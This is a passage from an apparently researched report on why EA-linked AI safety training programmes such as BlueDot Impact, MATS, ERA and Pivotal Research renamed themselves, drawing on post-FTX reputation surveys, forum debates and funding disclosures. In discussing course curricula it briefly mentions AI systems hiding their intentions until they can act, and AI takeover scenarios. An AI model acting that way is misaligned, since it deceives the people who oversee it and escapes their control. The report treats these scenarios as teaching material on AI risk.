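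The training organizations later gave several of the same reasons, including a new location, a change in what they did and confusion with similar names. The 2020 case also shows that effective altruists were already adjusting their wording for outsiders before FTX collapsed, so choosing a neutral name is not by itself evidence that the scandal caused a renaming. One case is not enough to tell how often such changes happened without a scandal, and FTX may have made them more common.

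The EA Consulting Network came closer to giving a reputational reason when it became Consultants for Impact. Its organizers wrote in their announcement that the new name gave them "greater brand independence and control", looked more professional, and better reflected the range of philosophical frameworks they drew on, which included effective altruism.

A reader replied that this seemed to imply EA was now "a toxic brand". The reader observed that the new website was still full of the movement's people, values and language but almost never used the words "effective altruism". The reader feared that if people who shared the movement's ideas stopped using its name, only the most hardcore members would be left to represent it.

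Consultants for Impact answered that the network had started as a community-building project to introduce consultants to EA ideas. It now helped organizations hire and helped consultants find high-impact jobs, and the new name described this work better and was a "broader entry point" for its audience. The organizers had also found the greater freedom over messaging, tone and visual design useful. When asked about the other frameworks, they mentioned ikigai, a Japanese idea of what makes life worthwhile, and flow theory, which is about the psychology of being absorbed in a task. They expected to keep agreeing with much of 80,000 Hours' career advice.

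In this reply, the organizers neither confirmed nor denied the suspicion. "Brand independence" might mean avoiding blame for other people's scandals, or just being free to design a website without following the movement's style. The organizers gave examples only of the second.

### Organizations that kept "existential risk"

Some organizations kept using the phrase "existential risk" after the FTX collapse. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handled the early MATS grants, still has its full name in the 2026 copyright notice on a copy of its website. SERI also still uses the phrase, and the University of Chicago offered a summer fellowship on existential risk in 2024.

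The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) survived the FTX collapse without changing their names, which makes it less likely that the collapse forced other organizations to drop "existential risk". However, BERI and SERI may have less to lose from the label than a programme that recruits software engineers, because BERI works with researchers who already know what it does and SERI belongs to a university that people trust.

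### What the public thought of effective altruism

A damaged reputation gives organizers a reason to change a name only if potential applicants know about the damage. Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, before or after the collapse. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) estimated that about 3% were genuinely aware of it, or 1% under a stricter test, roughly in line with polling from May 2022, six months before FTX failed.

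The tests are needed because people often claim to recognize terms they have never heard of. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities ran the second wave of its Pulse survey, with about 5,600 American adults. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. After asking people to explain effective altruism in their own words, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really knew of it.

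Most of those who knew of the movement liked it. In the first wave, from July to September 2024, *Pulse 2024* found that 51% of people who passed the strict test felt positive about effective altruism and 38% felt negative. Under the looser test, the figures were 70% and 22%. In the second wave, 65–70% were positive and 20–28% negative, depending on the test. The researchers found no reliable change between the waves, although the positive share under the strict test apparently rose by at least 14 percentage points. These percentages are rough because they come from small groups, since even 1% of 5,600 people is only 56.

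In the second wave, people who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower on average than those who had not. The averages were 4.4 and 5.6 under the strict test, and 4.5 and 5.5 under the looser one. Both differences were statistically significant.

An earlier comparison suggested an even larger gap. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a compilation of survey results from June 2023, gives an effect size of d = −1.5, with large uncertainty. The estimated difference between the two groups is therefore 1.5 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual answers vary, which is very large. But none of these comparisons can show how much of the difference FTX caused, because people who follow financial scandals may differ from others in ways that also affect their opinion of EA.

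The share of adults who had heard of FTX also fell between the two Pulse waves, from 19% to 16%. Among people who did not know of effective altruism, 57% responded positively to a description of it and 7% negatively, a slightly less favourable response than in 2024.

### Students and likely applicants

The opinions of the few thousand people who might apply matter more to a fellowship than national averages do. Awareness of effective altruism was higher among younger, well-educated adults, and highest among former students of certain elite universities, where these programmes do much of their recruiting.

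Rethink Priorities commissioned a campus survey between November 2022 and February 2023, just after the collapse. Of the 233 students it reached who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. In May 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked organizers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organizers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

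One commenter on the compilation pointed out that the campus survey could miss FTX's effect, because a student might think less of effective altruism after the collapse without mentioning FTX when asked to define the movement. It would have been better to ask students whether they had concerns about effective altruism and what they were.

Another commenter asked about people close to the movement but outside it, such as machine learning researchers and the San Francisco technology scene, who might have a much lower opinion of it than either members or the general public. Someone replied that they knew of nobody planning to study these groups. The compilers had also heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, and they found this plausible. The surveys are therefore least informative about machine learning researchers and policy staff, the people AI safety fellowships most want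 to recruit.

### Members and donors

Effective altruists reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by Moss and Sleegers, covers 1,312 members who answered questions in December 2022. Members' satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the crisis. That drop is larger than it may sound, because members rarely give very low scores. A commenter on the 2023 compilation calculated that satisfaction had fallen for 43% of 951 respondents and risen for 4%, an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations.

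Thirty-eight percent of respondents said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. Only 25% said it had given them concerns about the movement's principles, so those who wanted distance were mostly not rejecting its ideas. Respondents who gave higher priority to long-term causes, which included AI risk, were less likely to report wanting this distance. People who worked on AI safety were therefore probably less inclined than other members to hide the connection, at least in the first weeks.

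A year later, 398 members answered a follow-up survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and 31% of them said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. This is the strongest survey evidence that FTX may have affected the later renamings, because these members had individually done what the organizations are suspected of doing. The survey also took place after the change at MATS and before those at Pivotal and Meridian. However, the responses do not establish that FTX was the members' reason, and 398 volunteers may not represent the whole movement.

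In the full 2024 survey, members' average satisfaction was 7.11, compared with 7.26 in 2020. When asked how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement, 53% answered above the midpoint of the scale.

Donors may have given organizers another reason to prefer a name without "EA". Fundraisers quoted in the 2023 compilation said that a couple of major donors had become more cautious about building the EA movement, while fundraising for specific causes had hardly suffered. Their evidence was mostly anecdotal and came from raising money for Effective Ventures projects, one of which was BlueDot Impact.

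### What the movement's leaders decided about the name

In March 2023, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy brought together senior staff from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, along with William MacAskill. They discussed whether the movement should do less outreach under the EA name and more on behalf of particular causes. They were responding to the FTX collapse, but also to rapid progress in AI and the growing acceptance of concerns about AI's risks.

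After two meetings, the members filled in an anonymous survey. They rated the damage to the EA brand from FTX and associated events at an average of 4.5 out of 10, where 5 meant moderate damage. They all gave scores between 0 and 3 when asked whether effective altruists should abandon, or "taboo", the term, where 10 meant strong agreement. Three of the eight wanted to rename the EA Forum, and five were against it.

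All but one of the eight wanted to shift some outreach towards specific causes, though several worried about cutting back methods with a good record. They also agreed that the Centre for Effective Altruism should turn one of its three annual conferences into an event on existential risk or AI risk, mainly as an experiment. Six thought that much of the movement's outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem.

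The group had no power over other organizations' names, and most of its members led institutions with a large stake in the existing name. Even so, its conclusions weaken the case that FTX drove the removal of "existential risk". These leaders thought the EA brand had suffered, and they proposed to respond by talking more openly about existential risk. Open Philanthropy was also planning to spend a larger share of its money on specific causes before the group met.

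The Centre for Effective Altruism went further and recommitted to the movement's name and general principles. Its board had been open to other directions when hiring a new chief executive, but Zachary Robinson chose this one soon after his appointment and explained the decision on the EA Forum in August 2024. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that 20–25% more people used its programmes in 2025 than in 2024, after moderate declines in the two previous years.

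The centre believes that the public's view of the brand has "at least stabilized", although this relies on the Pulse survey from early 2025. It has an interest in believing this, but it also openly acknowledged the remaining damage. It had hoped to have seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because the brand's reputation made some candidates nervous. One woman was reluctant to apply for anything that would put "EA" on her CV, but later changed her mind and applied for a job at the centre.

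Her worry is relevant to training organizations because a course or fellowship is mostly useful afterwards as a line on a CV. A participant hoping to work in government might reasonably prefer a name they don't have to explain. This concern would apply much less to SERI MATS, because most employers didn't know what the initials stood for.

### The other explanations

Leaving a host organization almost completely explains the name change at MATS. It also helps explain why the Cambridge fellowship and BlueDot Impact took new names, but not why they chose the names they did. The Centre for the Governance of AI kept its name when it left Effective Ventures, but that name had never included its host's.

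ERA said it changed the fellowship's name the first time because of confusion between names, which is a good explanation. That reason doesn't explain BlueDot Impact's renaming well, because its founders accepted a new source of confusion to get the name they wanted.

The explanation that organizations changed their names because they narrowed their work to AI fits ERA's second change best. However, Open Philanthropy still called the recipient of its grant for the AI fellowship the "Existential Risks Alliance", so ERA's work could change without its name changing. The explanation fails for BlueDot Impact, which was still teaching a course on alternative proteins when it chose its name. It also fails for Meridian and for MATS, which was adding subjects when it dropped the Stanford prefix. Pivotal Research was still offering biosecurity as a separate subject when it announced its new name.

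The wish to recruit more widely is the hardest explanation to separate from FTX. A name can put people off because they dislike what it stands for or because it means nothing to them. The surveys suggest that unfamiliarity was much more common than dislike among the general public, and it would have been a reason to change a name in any year. Organizers may also have worried about reputation for reasons unrelated to FTX. The 2023 compilers thought negative reactions were more likely to come from the movement's perceived links with the technology industry, or from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more.

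These explanations largely account for the new names at BlueDot Impact and MATS and for the first Cambridge renaming. FTX's collapse could have played a larger part at Pivotal, whose move from Switzerland did not require it to drop "existential risk" from its name, and the largest part at Meridian.

### Why the announcements cannot settle the question

The organizers' silence about effective altruism's reputation is almost no evidence of whether they considered it when they changed their names. Most of them announced the new names on the EA Forum, where they also looked for mentors, staff and applicants. If they thought the movement's reputation was driving people away, they had good reasons not to say so there, because it would have offended some readers and started a long argument about FTX in the comments. Organizers who had never considered the movement's reputation would not have mentioned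 it either, so silence is about equally likely in both cases.

Pivotal's organizers may have had more than one reason for the new name, even if the reason they gave was sincere. They had certainly outgrown a name with "Swiss" in it. Once they needed a new one, they may have seen a convenient chance to drop "existential risk" as well. In that case, the move would explain why they renamed the fellowship in 2024, and concern about reputation might partly explain the name they chose.

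Earlier documents would be more informative, such as dated lists of candidate names or e-mails about why the team rejected some of them. If BlueDot Impact's survey about names also asked what people thought of "effective altruism", the answers would show whether the label's reputation was already a concern before FTX failed.

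## How did EA members and programme participants read the changes?

EA members were already arguing about whether to keep the name "effective altruism" by 2021, well before FTX failed. Most of what they wrote concerns local groups or the movement as a whole, so it applies to BlueDot Impact and the fellowships mainly by analogy. One 2025 essay, however, directly criticizes BlueDot's course material. Participants in the courses and fellowships have written much less, and hardly anything about names.

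### The case for a neutral name

In *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*, the person who ran EA Funds in 2021 argued that the movement's name could limit its growth by putting off some of the skilled students, academics, professionals and policymakers it hoped to attract. The writer suggested that organizations talk less about the brand and more about particular causes, and was interested in renaming EA Funds, which still had its old name in 2024.

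A commenter on the same post thought a better-fitting name would also attract people more suited to the jobs the movement needed to fill. Newcomers often first hear Peter Singer's argument for helping strangers in need, a thought experiment in which you can easily save a child drowning in a shallow pond. The commenter preferred to start with the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment about catastrophic risks, and hoped a different name would reduce the feeling of "bait-and-switch".

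About two months before FTX failed, a co-founder of Microsoft's EA chapter went further, arguing in *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* that people shouldn't have to be altruists to work on existential risk. An engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next few decades might kill you and everyone you know, and wanting to prevent that is ordinary self-preservation. In the co-founder's view, by treating this work as altruism, the movement lost people who would gladly work on the risks but did not accept arguments about future generations, as well as people who wanted to help the poor and found the talk of the far future bizarre.

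The author proposed either a new umbrella name, as Google did with Alphabet, or a separate movement to prevent extinction. The author gave talks at Microsoft about choosing effective charities, and made the proposal partly out of worry that colleagues would look the movement up afterwards, find that it focused mostly on existential risk, and feel duped.

One commenter objected with a calculation. It assumed a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which the whole field of AI safety could reduce by a tenth, and a person who does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person would have about a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. For an altruist this is an excellent bet, because it would save about 7,000 lives on average. For someone who cares only about their own survival, a whole career would reduce their risk of death by one in a million, and the commenter put the risk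 from a Covid vaccination at three times that.

The author accepted that this was a strong case against recruiting people through self-interest alone, but replied that the public and governments also had to take the risks seriously. The author argued that most people would support testing wastewater for new viruses because they were afraid of viruses.

The calculation matters for training organizations because they recruit people for careers, but few people choose a job by estimating their own chance of dying. A software engineer might join an AI safety fellowship because the research is interesting and the jobs pay well. The Microsoft organizer wanted to use good salaries and high status to attract such people. An organization that recruits them has little need for a name that refers to altruism.

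### A neutral name in Rotterdam

In 2020 six students founded an EA group at Erasmus University Rotterdam and named it Positive Impact Society Erasmus (PISE). They explained the choice in *Why EA groups should not use "Effective Altruism" in their name*. Words ending in "-ism" reminded people of religion and political ideology, many Dutch students didn't know the word "altruism", and the Dutch translation sounded forced. The new name also matched the university's slogan about positive societal impact. The group still used the EA lightbulb in its logo and mentioned EA at almost all its events.

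The group grew from six active members to 24 in six months, and the founders credited the name with attracting two or three of them. One commenter added that a separate name would protect the wider movement if a local group attracted bad publicity. Another worried that the group would drift. A group with "effective altruism" in its name could easily turn down a proposal to promote recycling, but a group named for positive impact would find it harder to refuse, because recycling has a positive impact too. A third recalled that a college group called Effective Animal Advocacy dropped "effective" after its founder left and then turned to general animal welfare.

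A year later the Rotterdam organizers had changed their minds. In *Should you use EA in your group name?*, they reported a survey of the 82 students who had taken part long term, of whom 41 replied:

| Preference | Students |
|---|---|
| Positive Impact Society Erasmus | 8 |
| No preference | 19 |
| EA Erasmus | 14 |

About half of the eight who preferred the neutral name had already dropped out because they disliked EA's ideas or its academic approach. The organizers also asked students outside the group to look through its social media pages. Some still hadn't noticed the connection with EA after an hour. Others called the group "too fuzzy" but became enthusiastic once someone explained EA. The organizers concluded that the neutral name's drawbacks had outweighed its advantages, and that the group had probably grown for other reasons, such as a warmer atmosphere.

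The survey is hard to interpret because it has biases in both directions. The organizers pointed out that it reached only people who had joined under the neutral name, which should have favoured that name. A commenter replied that these people had since spent months learning about effective altruism and had probably come to like the term, and suggested showing the names to students who had never heard of EA.

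Unlike the training organizations, PISE also aimed to find future effective altruists, who could have searched for the movement online if they had seen its name. BlueDot Impact wants people to work on AI safety, and they can search for that. The Rotterdam students' complaint about vagueness applies to the training organizations too, since "BlueDot Impact" and "Pivotal Research" are no more informative than "Positive Impact Society". Both organizations make up for this by stating the subject in their course titles and advertisements.

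### From EA groups to AI safety groups

Other student organizers kept their EA group and started new ones beside it. During the 2022–23 academic year, the EA group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison helped set up separate student groups for animal advocacy, biosecurity and AI safety, and a fourth called Good Futures. The organizers estimated that after one semester about nine more students were considering high-impact careers. They attributed this mainly to the extra outreach opportunities the university gave the new groups. But the split fragmented the members' social life and sense of identity, and the organizers worried that the new groups might drift from their original values.

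The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative describes itself as "an incubator for high-impact careers", which still sounds like effective altruism. Effective Altruism UW–Madison has kept its name. It directs students to three of the new groups and says they share many of its values.

The number of AI safety groups at universities grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years, and many of them had been part of EA groups. Organizers from 13 groups pooled their experience in *AI Safety University Organizing*, and about 15 people voted on a list of claims at a workshop. The published counts include some half votes.

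| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if it sounds doomy | 3.5 | 8 |
| It is fine to hold social or work sessions jointly with the university's EA club | 3.5 | 9 |

The organizers were much less certain whether AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA. Some thought students curious about one subject might stay away because of the other, or that EA's reputation would affect the AI group. Others valued the motivation members got from EA, especially where the same people ran both clubs. They suggested occasional joint events as a compromise.

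These organizers wanted some distance from effective altruism, but nearly all wanted to tell students openly about catastrophic risk. Most voted against sounding doomy, and they thought groups had plenty of freedom in how to describe the danger, for example as "existential risks", "global catastrophic risks" or "risks from advanced AI".

*Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* noted that an EA group can change direction more easily than an AI safety group if another problem turns out to be more urgent. A better name would not fix this disadvantage. An AI safety group might also do harm by accident if its members end up making AI systems more capable. However, the piece acknowledged that many successful movements had concentrated on a specific problem.

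### "The soul of EA is in trouble"

The fullest criticism of neutral branding from inside the movement is *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, published on Substack and copied to the EA Forum. The essay accepts much of the case for neutral names, agreeing that labels have negative associations that make alliances harder to build and that nobody working on AI safety has to advertise where they got the idea. It objects when people go on to disparage the movement, but most of it is about a different worry, that they will forget why they wanted to work on AI safety.

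The argument starts from the difference between means and ends. Effective altruists took up AI safety because they thought it was the best way to do good. Organizations then recruited people who had never followed that reasoning, and began working on less controversial questions to gain credibility, staff and political connections, which they expected to use later to reduce existential risk. The author compares them to a young idealist who enters politics, makes repeated compromises and eventually votes for whatever the party wants. People who pretend to hold different priorities to reach a goal may find it easier to adopt those priorities than to keep remembering that they are pretending.

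The author also thinks "AI safety" is too vague to preserve the original purpose. Someone who makes an AI system less racist or stops petty scams is working on AI safety in some sense, but does little for the long-run future. The more successful organizations are reluctant to talk about AI killing everyone because they fear losing talented recruits and partners.

Some people defend the new focus as more honest, since the people running the movement's programmes had always judged them largely by how many participants moved into AI careers. The author thinks this defence assumes that the question of which problem to work on is already settled. If the aim was to do the most good, some participants might rightly have chosen to work on animal welfare, or might have found a mistake in the case for AI. The author's clearest example of the trend is 80,000 Hours, which used to help people compare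 problems and has since made AI its strategic focus.

The author says the essay grew out of a retreat run by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name but kept the same causes. Only three or four of the roughly 25 attendees were vegetarian or vegan; the author would have expected about 70%. When someone gave a short talk on earning to give, most people nodded politely, some asked basic questions such as whether governments should do this instead, and a few were mildly offended. The author labels the account "fictionalized", so readers cannot check the numbers, and it illustrates the worry without being evidence about any real group.

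The author would like people in AI safety to keep thinking about factory farming and children dying of disease, partly because anyone who claims that their AI project helps the world most should be able to explain why it matters more than those horrors. The author doubts that some of the currently popular policy work would pass this test, but does not think the movement has reached a crisis and names several AI researchers who still engage with its moral questions.

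A reader on Substack disagreed with the essay about veganism, which they called one of the least cost-effective ways to do good and a form of moral signalling that had always put them off EA. But the reader thought the essay understated the main problem. In their view, people who expect powerful AI very soon feel they have no time to check their assumptions, so they rely on experts' quick judgements. The reader argued that if these people set EA's principles aside until they have power, nobody will be left to hold the debates they need to use that power well.

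### Three ways to lose the purpose

A commenter on the EA Forum copy described three ways an organization might gain influence and then fail to use it against existential risk.

1. Its leaders remember the goal but keep postponing it. There is always more influence to gain, and they are never sure that the critical moment has arrived, so they miss it.
2. Their values change a little at a time. The commenter took this from a story by the blogger Scott Alexander about a Gandhi who takes pills that make him more willing to commit murder, with each pill making him readier to take the next. In an organization, new staff from outside the movement might alter the culture slightly, which leads some of the people most worried about existential risk to leave, which alters it further.
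3. They follow status. Among effective altruists, people gain respect by reducing existential risk. In the wider world they gain it by building popular products or taking up well-known issues such as discrimination, so they gradually do that instead.

The commenter guessed that the third was the most common, though without much confidence, and did not think the answer was to stay small.

The training organizations' history supports only part of this worry. BlueDot Impact stopped teaching alternative proteins, and ERA closed its climate and nuclear tracks, so their participants have fewer chances to compare problems. But BlueDot also changed its stated mission from helping people find high-impact careers to protecting humanity, which does not suggest a drift towards everyday issues.

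### The dispute over BlueDot's reading list

The essay's most specific criticism is that BlueDot's most accessible summary of AI risks covered discrimination, copyright, worker exploitation, privacy, reduced social connection and self-driving car accidents before "real risks". The author had met several course graduates with impressive résumés who seemed not to know that existential risk was a concern at all. In a footnote, the author says they chose BlueDot because its curriculum was public, and that they had seen worse elsewhere.

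The essay's description closely matches BlueDot Impact's *What risks does AI pose?*. Adam Jones wrote it for the organization in February 2024, and BlueDot used it in its AI governance course. The description is right that all six subjects come first, followed by disinformation. But Jones mentions bioterrorism, nuclear war and AI systems trying to take control in his opening paragraph, and well over half the text covers catastrophes. He explains how people might lose control of AI gradually or suddenly, and why an AI system might hide its intentions until it could act on them.

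Two features of the text support the criticism. Jones never uses the words "existential risk" or "extinction", although he writes that humanity might waste "most of our potential", which is close to the usual definition of existential risk. He also doesn't rank the risks. The introduction to an audio version asked participants to imagine futures in which different combinations of the risks came true, which is different from asking which would be worst. The essayist would have minded the long list less if the course had made participants compare how serious the risks were.

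The rest of the course often dealt with catastrophe. In *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, an earlier version of the curriculum, the second week was an 80-minute introduction to potential catastrophic risks. The later readings in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* podcast include a textbook extract called "Rogue AIs" and an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety. When BlueDot updated the *Governance Course* in April 2025, it introduced the readings as a way to understand how to "reduce extreme risks".

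A graduate who had never heard of existential risk must therefore have missed or forgotten a lot, which is quite possible. The university organizers found that many participants do not read carefully at home, and someone who stopped halfway through Jones's text would remember mostly discrimination and privacy. Graduates may also have known about AI takeover without knowing the movement's term for it. The author doesn't say how many graduates were unaware, what they were asked or which course they had taken.

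BlueDot now recommends that newcomers start with a different course, *AGI Strategy*, which takes about 25 hours. The required readings in its unit on threats, *Pathways to Harm*, include "Catastrophic AI Scenarios", "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", and articles on bioterrorism and AI-assisted coups. None of the titles refers to copyright or discrimination. According to the course outline, participants then spend 35 minutes deciding which threats matter most, and can go on to study concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

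These changes address the complaint about everyday harms, though there is no sign that BlueDot made them because of the essay. They only partly address the one about moral reasoning. Participants spend 20 minutes of the first unit on the question "What future do you want?", but the titles of the first three units don't suggest that participants compare AI with global poverty or factory farming. Graduates would now almost certainly learn about the dangers of AI, but they might never ask whether another problem deserved their career more.

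### Jokes about names

Effective altruists have also joked about the trend. On 1 April 2023 the EA Forum team announced, in *It's "The EA-Adjacent Forum" now*, that it was renaming the site because so many users preferred to call themselves "EA-adjacent". People often use the term to admit a connection with the movement without claiming membership. The team listed the choice of fonts among its deep disagreements with other effective altruists. One reader objected to the new label and claimed to be only "EA-adjacent-adjacent".

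A sharper joke appeared two years later, in a mock press release in which the Centre for Effective Altruism declared that it would no longer identify as an EA organization but would keep the same staff, methods and goals, "just with better PR". In it, a spokesman crossed out the letters "EA" on a stack of documents while insisting that the centre was not abandoning its roots. The piece mocked organizations that had grown with the movement's support and then distanced themselves from it. An editor's note warned readers not to guess which one was meant.

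Several commenters took the joke half seriously. One called it "valid commentary", another found it sad that it was so accurate, and a third thanked people who didn't hide their connection with EA. In another joke, Rethink Priorities had tested the brand and found that people loved the name but disliked the ideas, values and mission.

The training organizations' new names drew a milder remark. After the announcement by Pivotal Research (2024), a reader professed shock that EA now had two "Blue Dots" and two "Pivotals", and that none of the names included "effective", "institute" or "initiative". The reader still counted all of them as part of EA.

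The jokes show that by 2023 members knew the habit of avoiding the label well enough to laugh at it, and that by 2025 some resented it. They don't show how many did, because people who didn't object to the new names had little reason to comment.

### What participants say themselves

First-hand accounts by participants are rare. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a microbiologist in Nigeria praised the course for treating AI as a problem of incentives and institutions, and for making participants turn their ideas into a project. The microbiologist's project was a system for detecting new diseases in places with no wastewater network. The microbiologist mainly criticised discussions of AI strategy for assuming strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which many countries lack.

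A reader who was considering the course asked what someone would miss by studying the material alone. The graduate recommended joining a group but was unsure how useful the community was, and felt it was "biased towards some kind of people and location". Nobody in biosecurity had shown much interest in the disease project. The graduate did not mention effective altruism or the organization's name, so we can't tell whether either affected the decision to apply. The reader said this was the only first-person account of the course they had found, though BlueDot says it has trained over 10,000 people.

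Someone who had worked through the readings of the older AGI Safety Fundamentals course posted brief notes on the EA Forum. They felt they had learnt the vocabulary and the main threat scenarios, and could tell more easily when prominent people disagreed. They wished the course had included more arguments against the classic case for AI risk, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint in the essay about EA's soul. The difference may be because they took the technical course rather than the governance one.

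Organizers and members gave conflicting second-hand accounts of participants. The essay's author met graduates who had apparently missed the point. An organizer of an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on the advice from the 13 university groups, described the opposite experience. The group did not stress catastrophic risks at first but let the course materials introduce them, so participants gradually came to understand them. One regular was a physics professor who joined to learn how to reduce bias in her research and found that AI safety was a much bigger subject than she had expected.

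## Do the new names conceal where the programmes came from?

None of the new names is false. "Pivotal Research" doesn't indicate who founded the organization, so a critic has to argue that the name misleads by omission. The argument would be roughly that effective altruists founded the programme and a funder close to the movement pays for it, but it presents itself as a neutral place to learn about AI. The critic would conclude that applicants can't judge whether the founders' views affect whom it selects and what it teaches, and that neither can employers who see it on a CV or policymakers who read a fellow's paper.

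The charge is only fair if the information is hard to find and would change somebody's decision.

### What outside critics have said

Apparently no outside critic has accused BlueDot Impact, MATS, ERA or Pivotal Research of using new names to conceal their origins. The nearest example is the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which describes how the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Tarbell's donors include Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund, and the Examiner considers all the donors it lists strongly connected to effective altruism.

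That complaint is stronger here than it would be against the four programmes. Someone reading a news article has no dealings with Tarbell and no reason to look up who pays the reporter, whereas someone taking a BlueDot course at least knows who runs it.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a news site about AI that discloses its funding in a few words. Its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses in brackets that Coefficient Giving is the site's primary funder and, later, that a man whose argument it describes has donated to Tarbell.

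Two other critics come close to the charge, but neither is writing about training:

- Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* criticizes Irreplaceable, a group that recruits students to lead protests against AI. Protos found that the group mentioned two funds on its privacy page but disclosed no donors.
- From the New World, a newsletter, reprints a complaint about the "nonpartisan and official-sounding names" of groups that effective altruists funded and led. One is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which does run fellowships, but the critic objects to its influence on legislators. The centre also never dropped an EA label.

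Most hostile coverage is about power over AI policy. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organizations tied to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that the memo also called their ideology globalist and sectarian, and that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

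These critics would presumably dislike a fellowship run by effective altruists just as much if it had "effective altruism" in its name, so restoring the old labels would not satisfy them.

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes a different accusation, that the movement used global poverty to attract people and then turned to AI doom. This doesn't fit the renamed programmes well, because they advertise AI safety and teach it. If anything, an applicant to a local EA group in 2021 had more reason to be surprised by what it offered.

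No scholar seems to have accused the programmes of concealing their origins in academic work. The programmes are small, and scholars interested in effective altruism's influence have larger subjects to study.

### An insider's complaint about individuals

Effective altruists have made a related complaint about one another. In an essay on "EA adjacency", one of them accused prominent members of being misleadingly evasive about their ties to the movement and blamed this on trauma from the FTX collapse.

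The main examples were Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had answered questions about effective altruism as if they barely knew it. Their connections to the movement are easy to check. Transformer notes that Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and that Askell has publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. The essayist thought most people would find it reasonable to call such answers lies, but chose not to, partly because a hostile interviewer might have selected the quotations.

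The essayist considered several explanations. Some members had learnt at university to fear guilt by association, and some had probably taken timid advice from communications consultants. Others used their own definition of "effective altruist", which covered only fanatical utilitarians. But the essayist's main explanation was emotional. People who had watched a student club grow into a worldwide movement with tens of billions of dollars behind it saw more than half the money disappear in two or three days. They imagined that everyone else blamed them, although outsiders had hardly noticed the movement's part in the story.

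The essayist admits that the trauma theory is speculation about other people's minds. It also fits BlueDot Impact badly, since the founders were considering new names before anything had happened that could have traumatized them. The belief that outsiders barely know the movement exists is also out of date. By October 2026, *Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer in The Standard, was calling it "one of the most contested ideas in Washington and Silicon Valley".

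The essayist accepts that people may leave the EA Forum, stop using the label and discuss AI safety without it, which can bring in others who care about the subject. The essayist objects only to being evasive when somebody asks directly. By that standard, an organization may change its name if it answers questions about its past openly.

### Why organizations are different

Amodei and Askell know what they believe and which conferences they went to, so they are responsible if they give a misleading answer about it. An organization doesn't have beliefs the way a person does. Some of MATS's roughly 70 staff are effective altruists, others probably disagree with the movement, and a few may never have thought about it. Nobody can answer for all of them, and putting a name on a website is different from answering a question.

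In other ways an organization owes people more openness than an individual does. A person may reasonably keep their moral views private, as many do their religion. A charity-funded programme that asks strangers to spend hours on application essays has no similar claim to keep its funders private. The essay's complaint therefore doesn't apply unchanged to the programmes, which have less need than an individual to explain their beliefs but more need to explain their funding.

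Nobody seems to have publicly asked any of the four whether it is still part of effective altruism. The organizers answered many other awkward questions from readers, but those answers are little evidence of how they would answer this one.

### What each programme discloses

An applicant is more likely to look at a website than to question the staff, so the table compares what the programmes themselves publish with the information in older announcements and the funder's records. Dates in the third column are those of the copies consulted, except for Pivotal's, which is the date of the last edit.

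| Programme | Its own account of its origins and funders | Date | Announcements and calls | Grant records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Reading groups in Cambridge; Dewi Erwan as chief executive; total raised, but no funder | 27 November 2026 | EA Cambridge and the founders (2022) | Funder |
| MATS | Both co-founders; SERI, in one biography; donors, on a separate page | 19 November 2026 (team page) | SERI (2023) | Funder and SERI |
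| ERA | No former name, founder or funder on its home, about or applicant pages | 12 August, 15 January and 11 October 2026 | CERI (2022); funder and fiscal sponsor (2023) | Funder and longer former name |
| Pivotal Research | Former name, in an EA Forum entry edited by its co-director | 16 January 2025 | CHERI and the change of directors (2024) | Funder and former name |

MATS is the most open about money, because it publishes its donations. It is less direct about its origins. The team page mentions SERI only in Ryan Kidd's biography, and a reader would not learn from this that the programme itself started at SERI.

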